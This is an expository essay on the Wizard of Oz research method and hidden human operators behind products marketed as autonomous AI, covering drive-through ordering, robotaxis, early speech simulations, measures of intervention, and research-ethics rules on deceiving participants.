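# The Wizard of Oz method and hidden human operators in AI products

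## Hidden operators, autonomy claims and how to measure them

A hidden operator is a person who does part or all of the work of a machine that other people believe is automatic. Researchers have used hidden operators since the 1960s to test computer systems that nobody could yet build, and companies have used them to run products that they sold as artificial intelligence. In *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, found that an early product of Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company, relied on hidden operators to take drive-through orders. When a customer ordered at the speaker, software turned the words into text, and a worker in the Philippines or India read the text on a screen and typed the order into the restaurant's system. Software then converted the confirmation to audio, which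 the customer heard in a synthetic voice.

The customer gets the same burger whoever types the order. But the restaurant chain may have bought the system to spend less on order takers, an investor may have bought shares believing the software could spread to thousands of restaurants without thousands of typists, and the customer may mind that a stranger abroad is reading along. All of them rely on a belief about how much the machine does alone. The questions are when hiding an operator is a reasonable way to test or run a machine, when it is a deception, and whether companies that do it should follow the same rules as researchers.

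In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces some or all of the responses of a system that participants believe is automatic. J. F. Kelley coined the term in the early 1980s while he was developing a calendar program. The name refers to the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's novel. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) describes an operator who replaces part or all of a system's decision process, and *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) also allows for a person who mimics the system only partially. Kelley's own explanation, which the Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for usability professionals, reprints, is broader and includes sessions whose participants know about the person beforehand. When participants do not know, he hoped the experimenter would always tell them at the debriefing, the conversation after the session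 about what the researchers hid and why.

Researchers still use the method, even though they can now have participants interact with a real AI model. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), the experimenters told participants that an autonomous AI system was judging the same moral dilemmas as they were. In fact, a human assistant triggered prerecorded messages in a robotic voice, in an order fixed in advance, so the researchers controlled what the "AI" said and when. They fully debriefed everyone afterwards.

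An autonomy claim is a statement, or an impression deliberately given, that a system does a particular task without human help. Examples include a statement in a stock-market filing that a product eliminates human order taking, and a robotic voice chosen to make listeners think of a machine. Because each claim is about a particular task, it was true that the drive-through system described above recognised speech by itself, but false that it took orders by itself. Using human help is not deceptive in itself. Amazon runs a platform on which software can pass small jobs to people, and has sold it openly under the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence".

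### What the hidden person does

People in the industry use "human in the loop" for almost any human role in an automated process, so the phrase conveys little about what the person does. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) drew more exact distinctions in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, using interviews with French platform workers and companies and a questionnaire that 908 workers completed. They sorted the low-paid online work behind AI into preparation (producing and labelling training data), impersonation (doing the algorithm's job) and verification (checking its output). *Where does AI come from?* (2025) restates these categories and cites the label "deceptive AI" for impersonation that a company conceals.

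Human work to prepare an AI system doesn't undermine a claim that the system is autonomous. People may label thousands of dog photographs to train the software, but the finished software can sort a new photograph without them. Tubaro and her co-authors' scheme of preparation, verification and impersonation is too coarse for work on live tasks. They acknowledge that verification and impersonation overlap when people correct errors in real time, so it helps to separate five roles.

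A person can do the whole task while the product appears to be automated. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up, played its email scheduling assistant for eight months, answering every request by hand, before the company had written the software. In May 2019, people placed up to a quarter of the calls from Google's Duplex, which telephones restaurants to book tables.

The drive-through worker instead enters the output that the machine then delivers. Software does real work at both ends, but the worker settles what the customer ordered. An experiment by Miniota and colleagues compared entering output with performing it in full. Five novice operators controlled a talking robot head in 75 five-minute conversations. With the most restricted interface, they read a transcript and pressed buttons, mostly for pre-written lines that the robot spoke in a synthetic voice. With a virtual-reality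 headset, the operator's own speech, gaze and facial expressions went straight to the robot. Users preferred the headset version, in which a person supplied more of the robot's behaviour, so judging a machine by how well it performs can mean crediting it with a person's abilities.

In the next arrangement, the machine produces a complete draft and a person approves or corrects it before the user sees it. Julie Desk moved to this arrangement once it had software. By the company's account, the machine got 80 percent right and operators corrected the other 20 percent, but an operator had to approve every reply.

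A person can also advise the machine when it sends a request. The robotaxi company Waymo describes this role in *Advice, not control* (2026). It says that its remote agents do not watch the cars continuously and that the driving software can use or reject an agent's answer.

Finally, a person can review the output afterwards, to check the system or to train it. One worker whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed spent six months listening to short recordings from a voice assistant and correcting its transcriptions, long after the users had their answers. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where customers took goods from the shelf and left without a checkout, are harder to classify. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* recounts a press report, based on an anonymous source, of as many as 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. Amazon disputes the report and says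 that far fewer people did this work, without giving a number. Even with an agreed number, one would need to know whether customers were billed only after the review. If they were, the reviewers were correcting before delivery.

Operators in different roles affect an autonomy claim differently because the system would lose different things without them. If operators do the whole task or enter the output, the user would get nothing without them, so a claim that the machine does the task alone is false. Without its approvers, Julie Desk would still have sent replies, but about one in five would have been wrong. Without advisers, most tasks would probably go through and some would stall. Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars will typically pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. But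 advice still has consequences. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant had given it wrong information. Without reviewers, the user would notice no immediate difference, though the system might improve more slowly.

This ranking holds only when the humans are involved equally often. A person who advises the software on every task undercuts the autonomy claim more than one who takes over one call in a thousand. So a description of the human's role also needs to state how often that person is involved.

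### Three measures and one invented drive-through

The unassisted completion rate is the share of all tasks finished with no action by anyone on the provider's or the customer's side. For a drive-through, the provider is the technology company, including its contractors, and the customer is the restaurant that bought the system. The driver who places the order does not count as help, and neither does a reviewer who listens to the recording the next day, because the task is over by then.

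The intervention rate is how often a person steps in, measured per task, per mile or per hour, and it can't be interpreted without its unit.

The operator ratio is the number of units in service (cars, robots, drive-through lanes) per operator on duty.

Measuring a system's autonomy depends on whose help counts. Suppose a system handles 100 restaurant orders. In 5 of them, no human is involved. In 10, a remote agent approves the machine's draft unchanged. In 20, the agent corrects the draft, and in 60 the agent types the order from scratch. In the remaining 5, the system gets stuck and a restaurant employee takes over.

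| Whose help counts | Orders with help | "No intervention" rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant staff only | 5 | 95% |
| Staff, and agents who type the order | 65 | 35% |
| Staff, and agents who type or correct | 85 | 15% |
| Anyone, including agents who only approve | 95 | 5% |

The system is the same in every row. A company that quotes 95 percent has calculated the figure correctly, but a reader could take it to mean that the software handled 95 orders alone, when it handled only 5. Presto published figures with a similar omission. The SEC found that its "non-intervention" rates left out the company's own remote agents.

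The unassisted completion rate here is 5 percent, the bottom row. It is the strictest figure and the hardest to game, but it measures how often the software finishes an order without help, not how often it gets one right. The software in the example drafted 15 orders correctly, but only 5 count toward the rate. The rate also depends on how readily operators step in. In *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's chief executive told Restaurant Business that agents stepped in too often, which lowered the AI's measured efficiency and kept it from learning from unusual orders. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point is sound, though limited. The only way to find out how many interventions were unnecessary is to let the software run without them and count the errors.

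Intervention rates are also hard to compare because two honest counts may cover different events. A February 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares two figures for Waymo. An anonymous former remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles, or about one per 29,000 miles. The letter describes the reason for the gap as unclear. The operator may have used "disengage" for many events that fell outside the definition behind the published figure, or one of the two numbers may be wrong. Nobody can tell which without a shared definition of the event.

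The operator ratio is easier to check from outside because it needs only a staff roster and a count of machines. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This overestimates the true ratio because some cars are always parked or charging. If half were on the road, the ratio would be about 21 cars per agent.

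The same figures limit the average human time per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can use at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time if each agent handles one request at a time. This rules out one person secretly driving each car. It does not show how often the cars need help, since 1.8 minutes could cover one long problem or ten short questions. Senator Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, for this figure, and all seven refused to provide it.

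### Whom a claim can mislead

Autonomy claims reach five audiences, and the damage differs for each.

Users may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. The public was angry in 2019 when the press revealed that workers listened to people's conversations with smart assistants.

Business buyers pay for labour savings. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) describes a pitch to restaurant chains desperate to hold down wage costs. If the supplier employs a typist for every order, the wage bill has moved to a cheaper country, and the buyer's savings last only as long as the supplier can afford the typists.

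Investors pay for growth that doesn't require matching growth in staff. An analyst who covered Presto's stock, for instance, had understood its rates to count any human help. Hype in this market is common, though its extent is uncertain. The investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019 and found evidence of AI in about 60 percent of them. Newspapers reported that the other 40 percent used no AI, but a lack of evidence doesn't prove that, nor does it show whether people were secretly doing the work.

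Regulators have to decide whether a machine is safe enough to operate among people who never agreed to use it, so they need to know what happens when its human operator is slow, mistaken or absent. The public forms views about jobs and about what machines can do. People who hear that a machine has replaced an order taker will not think to ask about the pay of the worker in Manila who now takes the orders.

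A Wizard of Oz study normally misleads only its participants, and only until the debriefing. The Mechanical Turk, the most famous machine with a hidden operator, fooled many more people. Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed this life-sized, chess-playing figure in Ottoman robes at the Viennese court in 1770. Before each game he opened the cabinet doors to display clockwork, while a chess master inside shifted out of view on a sliding seat. The chess master followed the game through magnets under the board and worked the figure's arm by candlelight. The Turk toured for decades, beat most opponents and played Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Many people suspected a trick. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Turk was not a real chess machine, but his reasoning was faulty. He argued that a real one would never lose, and the Turk sometimes did. A fire destroyed the Turk in 1854,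 and a full explanation appeared only in 1857.

The British design researcher Nigel Cross used the same arrangement as a research method. In *Can a machine design?*, Cross (2001) recalls his 1967 master's project, when computer-aided design was mostly hypothetical. He gave architects a small design problem and a "computer" they could consult by writing questions on cards in front of a closed-circuit television camera. In another room, a team of architects and building engineers wrote the answers, which appeared on the architect's screen after about 30 seconds. Cross ran ten sessions of about an hour each without telling the architects what to expect from the "computer". The architects said it sped up their work, because they accepted its answers as reliable, but that the sessions were hard and stressful. When he reversed the roles and had the "computer" produce the design, the strain moved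 to the people in the other room.

Cross gave the general argument in *The Automated Architect* (1977), a book based on his doctoral thesis. The user of a computer system sees only a console, and everything behind it is a "black box", so a researcher may as well put people in the box. They cost less than a working prototype, and the researcher can reprogram them by changing the rules they follow. Cross conceded that people lack a computer's speed and accuracy, but he thought several experts working at once could make up enough of the difference.

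## Laboratory studies in which a person played the computer

In Cross's study, architects and engineers answered every question themselves, and no program took over. J. F. Kelley used a hidden operator for a different purpose. He played the computer himself until his software could work without him, and he measured the software's performance only after he had stopped intervening.

### Kelley's calendar program

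*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes Calendar Access Language (CAL), a program Kelley wrote as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University with IBM's support. CAL was meant to let people with little computer experience store, find and change their appointments by typing English in their own words.

He began by interviewing 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars. He had assumed the program could ask for an ending time with every appointment, which suits a database, but some interviewees refused to think about when a distant meeting would end. He then wrote the functions that store, search and alter appointments, before the program had any way to process English.

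In the first round of sessions, participants typed at a terminal while Kelley, in another room, read their messages and sent back the replies that a finished program would have given. He used the sentences he collected to write a first language processor, which looked for keywords and key phrases and did not analyse grammar.

Fifteen participants then used this half-built program for one session each. The program answered when it could, and when it went wrong Kelley intercepted the exchange and supplied the right input or reply. After each session he added the words and phrasings it had failed to handle. He also ran difficult old messages through the new version to check that the additions had not broken anything.

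Kelley had his own terminal and a second screen that copied the participant's keystrokes, so he could start preparing a reply before the message arrived. A few times he used this link to free a participant's locked keyboard without their noticing. He told participants that he would be next door, "keeping more or less of an eye on the printout", and said nothing about intervening. Participants entered at least ten of their own appointments for the coming two weeks. If they never changed or looked up an appointment, he called on the intercom and asked them to pretend that someone wanted to move a meeting.

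Kelley stopped intervening when he judged that the program could run almost without his help. His main evidence was the slowing growth of its vocabulary. The first participant added 55 words to the dictionary and the second added 22. After about ten sessions growth had almost stopped, and a typical participant used only one or two words that nobody else had used. Six more people then used CAL with no operator and no changes between sessions.

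Those six stored 87 appointments. How well CAL did depends on what counts as an error, and Kelley added up the errors in stages:

| What counts as an error | Errors so far | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong appointment stayed in the calendar | 3 | 97% |
| Also: CAL stored a wrong appointment, and the user noticed and corrected it | 5 | 94% |
| Also: CAL gave up on a clear request | 7 | 92% |
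| Also: CAL was unsure or mistaken, and sorted it out by asking the user | 12 | 86% |

Kelley doubted that the last five cases were errors at all, since a good secretary would also have asked. All three of the worst errors came from one of the six participants, who typed "630" for "6:30", and that habit accounts for the whole gap between 97 and 100 percent. One of the requests CAL gave up on had the form "July 15 to 29", which no earlier participant had typed, and the program could read only the kinds of phrasing that somebody had already used. The paper's abstract applies the 86 to 97 percent range to storage and retrieval requests together, but the calculation covers only stored appointments.

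These figures come only from the sessions in which nobody helped the program. A success rate from the 15 earlier sessions would have reflected Kelley's understanding of English as well as the program's. Presto's "non-intervention" rates had the same defect.

No participant seriously questioned that a computer was acting alone, even though Kelley's typed "computer output" contained occasional spelling mistakes. He called the setup a "low-level deception". He interviewed participants on 16 topics after their sessions, but the paper reports no debriefing, though he may have held one. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) repeated his hope that researchers always disclose the deception, but did not say what he had told his own participants. He added that a real curtain had hung between him and them.

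### Typists in place of speech recognition

CAL's users typed, so Kelley did not have to handle speech. Researchers who wanted to study spoken input in the early 1980s had no adequate machine to test, and they used human operators for the whole experiment.

Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, trace the formal method to the Johns Hopkins laboratory of the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. They think it most likely that researchers there had the idea in 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". Zoltan, Weeks and Ford used the method in 1982 to compare typed and spoken requests to a program that managed a checking account. Before the spoken sessions, participants read out stock sentences, supposedly to train the computer to recognise their voices. The recogniser was actually an experimenter in another room who typed what they said.

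The training had no technical function. Zoltan and her colleagues staged it only to make participants more likely to believe, falsely, that the machine would understand them. Kelley had kept quiet about his part and let people assume that the computer was working on its own. Both are autonomy claims, but the staged one takes more explaining at a debriefing.

*Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, 1983) reports an IBM study of whether people would find an imperfect dictation machine useful. Participants dictated letters into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room typed their words into a terminal. The words appeared in front of the participant one at a time, as if a machine were recognising them. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five.

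The experiment varied the simulated machine's limits. Some versions required a pause between words and others accepted several words in a row. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited, and the system displayed only words within it. Gould and his colleagues concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. They thought a machine that needed pauses might still be useful if it had a large vocabulary. This is useful for engineers to know in advance, because separate words are easier to recognise than continuous speech.

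*Design Guidelines for Listening Typewriters* (1987), however, puts a good typist's speed at 60 to 70 words a minute and calls this a major drawback of such simulations. At Dundee University, Murray, Arnott and colleagues therefore replaced the typist with a shorthand-machine operator, who could follow speech of up to 200 words a minute with about 95 percent accuracy (*Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, 1990).

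Participants did not compose letters faster with the faster operator. In the first experiment, a partial replication of Gould's, they composed 7.9 words a minute, fewer than Gould's participants had, and rated the system worse than writing. In the second, they reached 10.9 words a minute by voice and 17.9 by hand. Murray and colleagues suspected that the editing commands, which were as primitive as Gould's, were to blame. People spoke only a word or two at a time because they dreaded going back to make corrections. Speech also did poorly in a later experiment with better commands. Only 21 percent of spoken words ended up in the finished document, against 68 percent of key presses with a simple text editor, and most participants spent about 17 minutes editing for every 5 minutes dictating. The researchers concluded that people would probably accept a speech-only machine only where they needed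 their hands free.

Two simulations of roughly the same machine therefore led to opposite advice. Gould had tested office workers, while the Dundee group used students in its early experiments, and the documents they wrote differed too. But the disagreement also shows how narrow the evidence from a simulation is. Each team tested one design, down to the command for erasing a word, and even perfect speech recognition by the hidden operator couldn't make up for a poor editing system.

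Simulation studies also tend to record people's opinions when they are most impressed. The 1987 guidelines describe a study in which a researcher named Johnson showed potential customers a video of a person who appeared to operate a listening typewriter. The customers valued the system much more highly right after the video than after they had discussed it with each other.

### Conditions for a useful simulation

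Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993), in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, argued that studying people as they use an existing crude program gives the wrong data. Speakers adjust their language to whoever they think is listening, as they do with children and foreigners. People who use a crude program adapt to its limits, so researchers learn little from their behaviour about what they would want from a better one. Recordings of two people talking don't help much either, because few people talk to a machine as they would to a travel agent.

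This argument supports deceiving participants as well as simulating the computer. In a 1991 review of the method, Norman Fraser and Nigel Gilbert objected to the deception on ethical grounds. Dahlbäck and colleagues replied that the differences they cared about, such as how often people use pronouns, lie largely outside conscious control, so participants who know that a person is typing cannot fake the pronouns they would have used with a computer. This reply is good for studies of grammar but weaker for studies of what people ask for or whether they like the system, which participants can report on more easily. The Linköping researchers debriefed everyone, explained why they had lied, and offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. They report some laughter and no complaints.

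*Design by simulation* (1997), part of the EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, draws on this early literature, including Fraser and Gilbert's review, and sets three conditions for a useful simulation:

- A person must be able to imitate the future system in realistic time. If the system will search and combine large amounts of data, no operator can keep up.
- The researchers need a detailed specification of how the system will behave, often more detailed than they would need to build it.
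- The task and the equipment must let the illusion hold.

The demand for a specification is circular, because researchers often run a simulation to find out what the specification should be. The handbook's solution is to repeat the simulation in phases. In the first phase, the operator uses full human abilities, with only the voice disguised. The researchers derive an initial vocabulary, grammar and set of rules from those sessions, and the operator must keep to them in the next phase. Kelley's procedure was also iterative, but he put what he had learned into the program, which gradually replaced him.

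Errors are the hardest part of a specification for the operator to follow. To simulate a future recogniser that gets 95 percent of words right, the operator would have to mishear a random 5 percent on purpose while following the conversation, which the handbook calls almost impossible. If the operator can type quickly enough, software can insert the errors at the right rate. Researchers can also degrade the sound that reaches the operator, but that makes a demanding job harder.

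Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their operators no particular weaknesses to imitate, because nobody could say what future systems would fail to understand, and because people are bad at consistently playing a partner who understands less than they do. This approach suits research on what people would say to a capable machine, but an operator who never mishears will mislead researchers trying to predict how satisfied customers will be with a particular product.

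Their practical advice came from about 150 dialogues with nine real or simulated systems, and from several failures. They tried a prototype that gave advice about taxes on property transfers, but its knowledge had gaps, and they could not write a task that kept participants away from the gaps. In another simulation, the operator had to give advice and could not answer similar questions consistently, even from the same person. A program for planning income tax failed because people did not want to reveal their own taxes and found an invented tax profile hard to learn. They drew three rules from this. Any real software the operator relies on must be complete and well tested. The task should be an open scenario with several acceptable outcomes, since detailed instructions lead participants to repeat the researcher's wording. The operator needs guidelines and a stock of ready answers, refined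 in pilot sessions. Some of their set-ups took 20 to 40 pilots.

Participants in such scenarios are still acting. Someone who pretends to buy a holiday in Greece will probably compare fewer hotels than someone spending real money. Dahlbäck and colleagues accepted that acting affects participants' goals and plans but thought it mattered less for their use of pronouns. Kelley's participants had less acting to do because they entered their own appointments.

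### How operators give themselves away

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 17 researchers and 3 professional voice interface designers who had run such studies. Nine of the 20 named delay as a problem, seven named hiding the operator, and seven named keeping the operator consistent. The paper's literature searches date from 2013, so the interviews describe the method before current language models.

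Delay is hard to reduce because most of it comes from the operator's tasks. The operator has to read or hear the message, decide what a machine would do, find the information and compose a reply. Of Kelley's participants who commented on speed, 10 of 14 in the sessions with interventions found CAL too slow, against 3 of 6 when it ran alone. Those numbers are small, but the operator's involvement did lengthen the response times. Some of Schlögl's interviewees attributed delay to operators having too much to watch at once, and others to operators having too little training.

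Dahlbäck and colleagues used software to speed up their operators' replies. The operators chose replies from menus holding about 40 pages of prepared text. One menu item immediately sent the word "Wait", which acknowledged the participant's message while the operator searched. Menus also filled in the database queries, because a misspelled query would fail and take more time. The prepared text also prevented many typing errors, which could have revealed the human operator because computers don't make small spelling mistakes.

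Green and Wei-Haas gave 38 University of Michigan students, in ten teams, a simple program that linked two personal computers, and asked them to design a home banking service. When the operator and the participant typed at the same moment, their letters mixed into gibberish on both screens, which a real bank's computer would not have produced. Several teams found that two operators worked better than one, because the second could look up the right reply and note the participant's difficulties. Some teams ran sessions in the engineering library with the operator at another machine in the same room, and participants often did not realise the operator was there.

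Overload gets worse as machines gain more ways of communicating. Some laboratories have split the work of controlling speech, gesture and a display among several people. This makes consistency difficult again, because the operators must behave like one machine. One of Schlögl's interviewees explained that when an operator is inconsistent, participants give feedback on whichever version of the system they happened to meet, and the researcher can't tell which one that was.

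An operator can also give better replies than the simulated system could, by drawing on common sense or on facts the system would not have. An alert participant can tell from such replies that a person is there, and the researcher learns nothing from them about the machine. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by limiting their operators to a fixed database of hotels and flights. If a participant asked for anything else, the operator had to answer that the information was unavailable. The operators were five customer-support workers hired through a freelancing website and trained to reply in a neutral tone. The participants believed they were planning a trip with a chatbot.

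At the end, Khadpe and colleagues asked each participant how they thought the system worked technically. They avoided asking directly whether it might be a person, since that would have suggested the idea. Two coders read the answers separately and identified the same 13 people as suspecting a human. Most of them had become suspicious because of a typing error or a slow reply. One participant was "like 90% sure it's not a bot". In a second experiment with 120 participants, 5 suspected a human.

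The paper gives the first rate as 10.4 percent, or 13 out of 125, but it also reports that 140 participants remained after the 13 were excluded, which would make the rate 13 out of 153, or 8.5 percent. Either way, about nine in ten showed no sign of suspicion. The true share of doubters could be higher, because an open question identifies only those who volunteer their doubts. Excluding doubters is standard practice, but if slow and clumsy replies cause suspicion, it removes some of the sessions in which the operator performed worst and makes the "system" look a little better than it was.

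Sound can give away an operator who is in the same room as the participant. In *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior*, Shrestha, Fermuller and colleagues (2023) asked people to command a robot by voice and gesture to do kitchen tasks such as cutting an onion, while a researcher secretly controlled it. In pilot sessions, participants could connect the clicks of the keyboard and mouse with the robot's movements, even when the researchers played random clicks to mask the real ones. The researchers then built a nearly silent remote control with soft rubber keys that fitted in a pocket. During the session, the researcher walked about, looked busy or stared at a phone, and stayed away from the control computer. After these changes no participant suspected anything, though the short paper doesn't give the number of participants.

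Suspicion rates among Kelley's, Khadpe's and Shrestha's participants cannot be compared directly because each team asked about suspicion differently. The three studies do support the handbook's conclusion that a careful operator can fool almost all participants almost all of the time, but the preparation can take considerable work. All the researchers Schlögl interviewed had written their own software for such studies, and one reported that a stable version had taken at least a month of one person's work.

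### The method when software can answer for itself

The original reason for hiding a person in typed conversation has largely gone. Kelley needed an operator because no program could handle whatever English people chose to type. A current language model can. It also replies faster than any typist and seldom misspells a word, which removes the two signs that most often made Khadpe's participants suspicious. A researcher who replaces the operator with a model is no longer running a Wizard of Oz study, because participants who believe no person is replying are right. If a person checks each of the model's drafts before participants see them, the study again has a hidden operator, who approves messages as Julie Desk's staff once did.

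Researchers still use people because they want control. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports a 2026 experiment in which each participant judged 18 moral dilemmas. In 12 of them, the supposed AI gave an answer that the researchers had chosen to go against most participants' norms. A real model might have varied its wording or declined to give some of those answers. Using recorded messages eliminated typing errors, composing delays and inconsistent answers, but it also meant that the "AI" could not respond to anything a participant said. The design therefore works for delivering a fixed verdict but would fail in a conversation.

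Machines that move among people are another reason to use a hidden operator. A language model can write a robot's lines, but picking up an onion or steering through traffic is a separate problem. With a hidden person controlling the machine, researchers can study how people will react to it before anyone has solved that problem. Kelley's favourite example, in his 2018 essay, is a supposedly automatic pizza delivery truck whose driver sat hidden in a box that covered the passenger seat.

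Some robot researchers now argue that a hidden operator distorts what they want to measure. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) point out that the operator repairs misheard speech, late replies and misunderstood requests, and that these failures probably determine whether people trust a robot in ordinary use. In late 2025 they ran a pilot study without an operator. Each participant sat alone in a room with a small robot, whose software handled the whole conversation using a language model. In one task, participants had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In another, they had ten minutes to trace a missing robot from technical logs, and the robot could only offer general advice on how to read them.

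One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when a participant seemed stuck, and the other mostly waited for a question. People trusted the helpful version more but did not reliably solve the tasks better with it. The difference in trust shrank as the spoken exchange broke down. The study was small, and dropouts meant the researchers could not assign everyone at random, so it is weak evidence about which version people trust more. It does support the methodological point, because an operator who repaired the conversation would have hidden the conditions under which the difference shrank.

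## Rules for researchers who hide an operator

None of the main codes of research ethics mentions hidden operators. Researchers who use hidden operators are subject to general rules about deceiving people, chiefly the American Psychological Association's ethics code, the US federal regulation known as the Common Rule, and the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. Kelley hoped that experimenters would admit the deception at the debriefing, but left that to their consciences. The written rules give researchers less discretion, though how much less depends on who runs and funds the study.

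### Psychologists' conditions for deception

Under standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, in force in its present form since 2017, psychologists may deceive participants only if they have determined that the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception and that no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they could reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

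A student who learns about the operator on Monday may tell a friend who is due to take part on Tuesday. The rule's outer deadline appears to let a researcher wait until the last session is over to tell participants, but until then the earlier ones keep a false belief about what computers can do.

Standard 8.08 adds a duty to correct any misconceptions that the psychologist knows participants have. A Wizard of Oz session deliberately creates at least one, the belief that no person is operating the system. Under Standard 8.03, psychologists normally need consent before they record someone's voice or image. When the design involves deception, they may instead ask at the debriefing for consent to use the recording, so participants can refuse after learning that a person was listening.

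Standard 7.06 of the American Psychological Association's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would replace the present standard. It would still ban deception where an honest method would work, but it would no longer require a separate judgement about whether the study's value justifies the deception. A trivial study that could only work by deception fails the present standard and might pass the new one. The draft would also hold psychologists who do research outside any institution to standards comparable to those for studies approved by a review board. Sixty-six groups commented on the draft, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), which expected a further draft. In August 2026 the revision was still in progress, and the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents* programme listed a session on it.

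### Two routes through the Common Rule

The Common Rule governs human-subjects research that US federal agencies conduct or support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the government first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. Under the revised version, an institutional review board must approve a study and check that researchers obtain informed consent. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution.

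Informed consent normally includes an explanation of the study's purposes and procedures. A full explanation would reveal the operator, so a Wizard of Oz study needs either a change to the consent rules or an exemption from them.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets the board waive or alter consent under five conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk. It must not be practicable without the waiver or alteration. If it uses identifiable data, it must not be practicable without that data. The waiver or alteration must not harm participants' rights and welfare. The researchers must give participants further relevant information afterwards "whenever appropriate".

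A board that alters consent can let the researcher leave the hidden typist out of the description of the procedures, but it cannot remove the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. If a reasonable person would want to know that a stranger is reading along, the board would have to waive consent altogether to keep the typist hidden.

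The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Khadpe's travel chatbot probably passes this test, since few people mind whether a person or a program looks up their hotels. The Linköping team's income-tax program would be harder to defend, because participants were reluctant to reveal their own taxes even to what they thought was a machine. A simulated counselling chatbot might well fail, because some people would confide in it only if they believed no person was listening.

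The other route is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no likely lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the researcher may collect only their spoken or written responses or audiovisual recordings. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions: the records do not readily identify anyone, their disclosure could not damage the participant, or a board checks the privacy protections.

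The exemption does not cover a study that deceives people about its nature or purposes unless they authorise the deception in advance. They do this by agreeing to take part after the researchers tell them that they will be misled or kept unaware. The researchers don't have to tell them what the deception is.

HHS (2017) published a federal advisory committee's guidance on how to apply the exemption. "Brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Studies that use sensors on the body do not qualify, which would exclude a robot experiment that measured heart rate through a wristband. In one of the guidance's examples, which qualifies, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey and learn that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The researchers then vary whether customers see suggested tips.

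In another example, students use a simulated dating app, and the date who rejects them is secretly a member of the research team. Although the students know in advance that the researchers are withholding some of the study's goals and methods, the committee refused the exemption because many students would probably feel shame and humiliation. A study can therefore hide a person and still qualify for the exemption if participants have agreed to be misled and the experience itself is harmless.

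A researcher might want 100 adults to spend half an hour planning a trip with a "chatbot" that a hidden worker operates. She could tell them, in the kind of wording Brown University recommends, that she will not explain some parts of the research until the study ends. The study is then exempt if the privacy condition holds. If she thinks even this warning would spoil the results, she has to convince a board that the study meets the five conditions for a waiver or alteration.

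Universities disagree about which studies can rely on participants' advance agreement to be deceived. Brown considers it sufficient for many studies. Texas A&M University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2024) permits it only for studies that fit the exemption, although it also calls disclosing the deception during consent an effective way to respect participants' autonomy.

Neither route guarantees a debriefing. The regulation does not require one for the exemption, and the HHS committee only advised researchers to consider it "as appropriate". In principle, the researcher with the travel chatbot could promise an explanation at the end, give a vague one, and never mention the worker. The APA code forbids psychologists from doing this, but it doesn't apply to computer scientists.

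### Honesty in the ACM code

Principle 1.3 of the ACM's 2018 code of ethics asks computing professionals to tell the appropriate parties what a system can do, where it falls short and what might go wrong. It also makes deliberately false or misleading claims a violation, with no exception for experiments. Taken literally, it forbids a researcher to tell participants that a program understands English when a colleague in the next room is interpreting their words.

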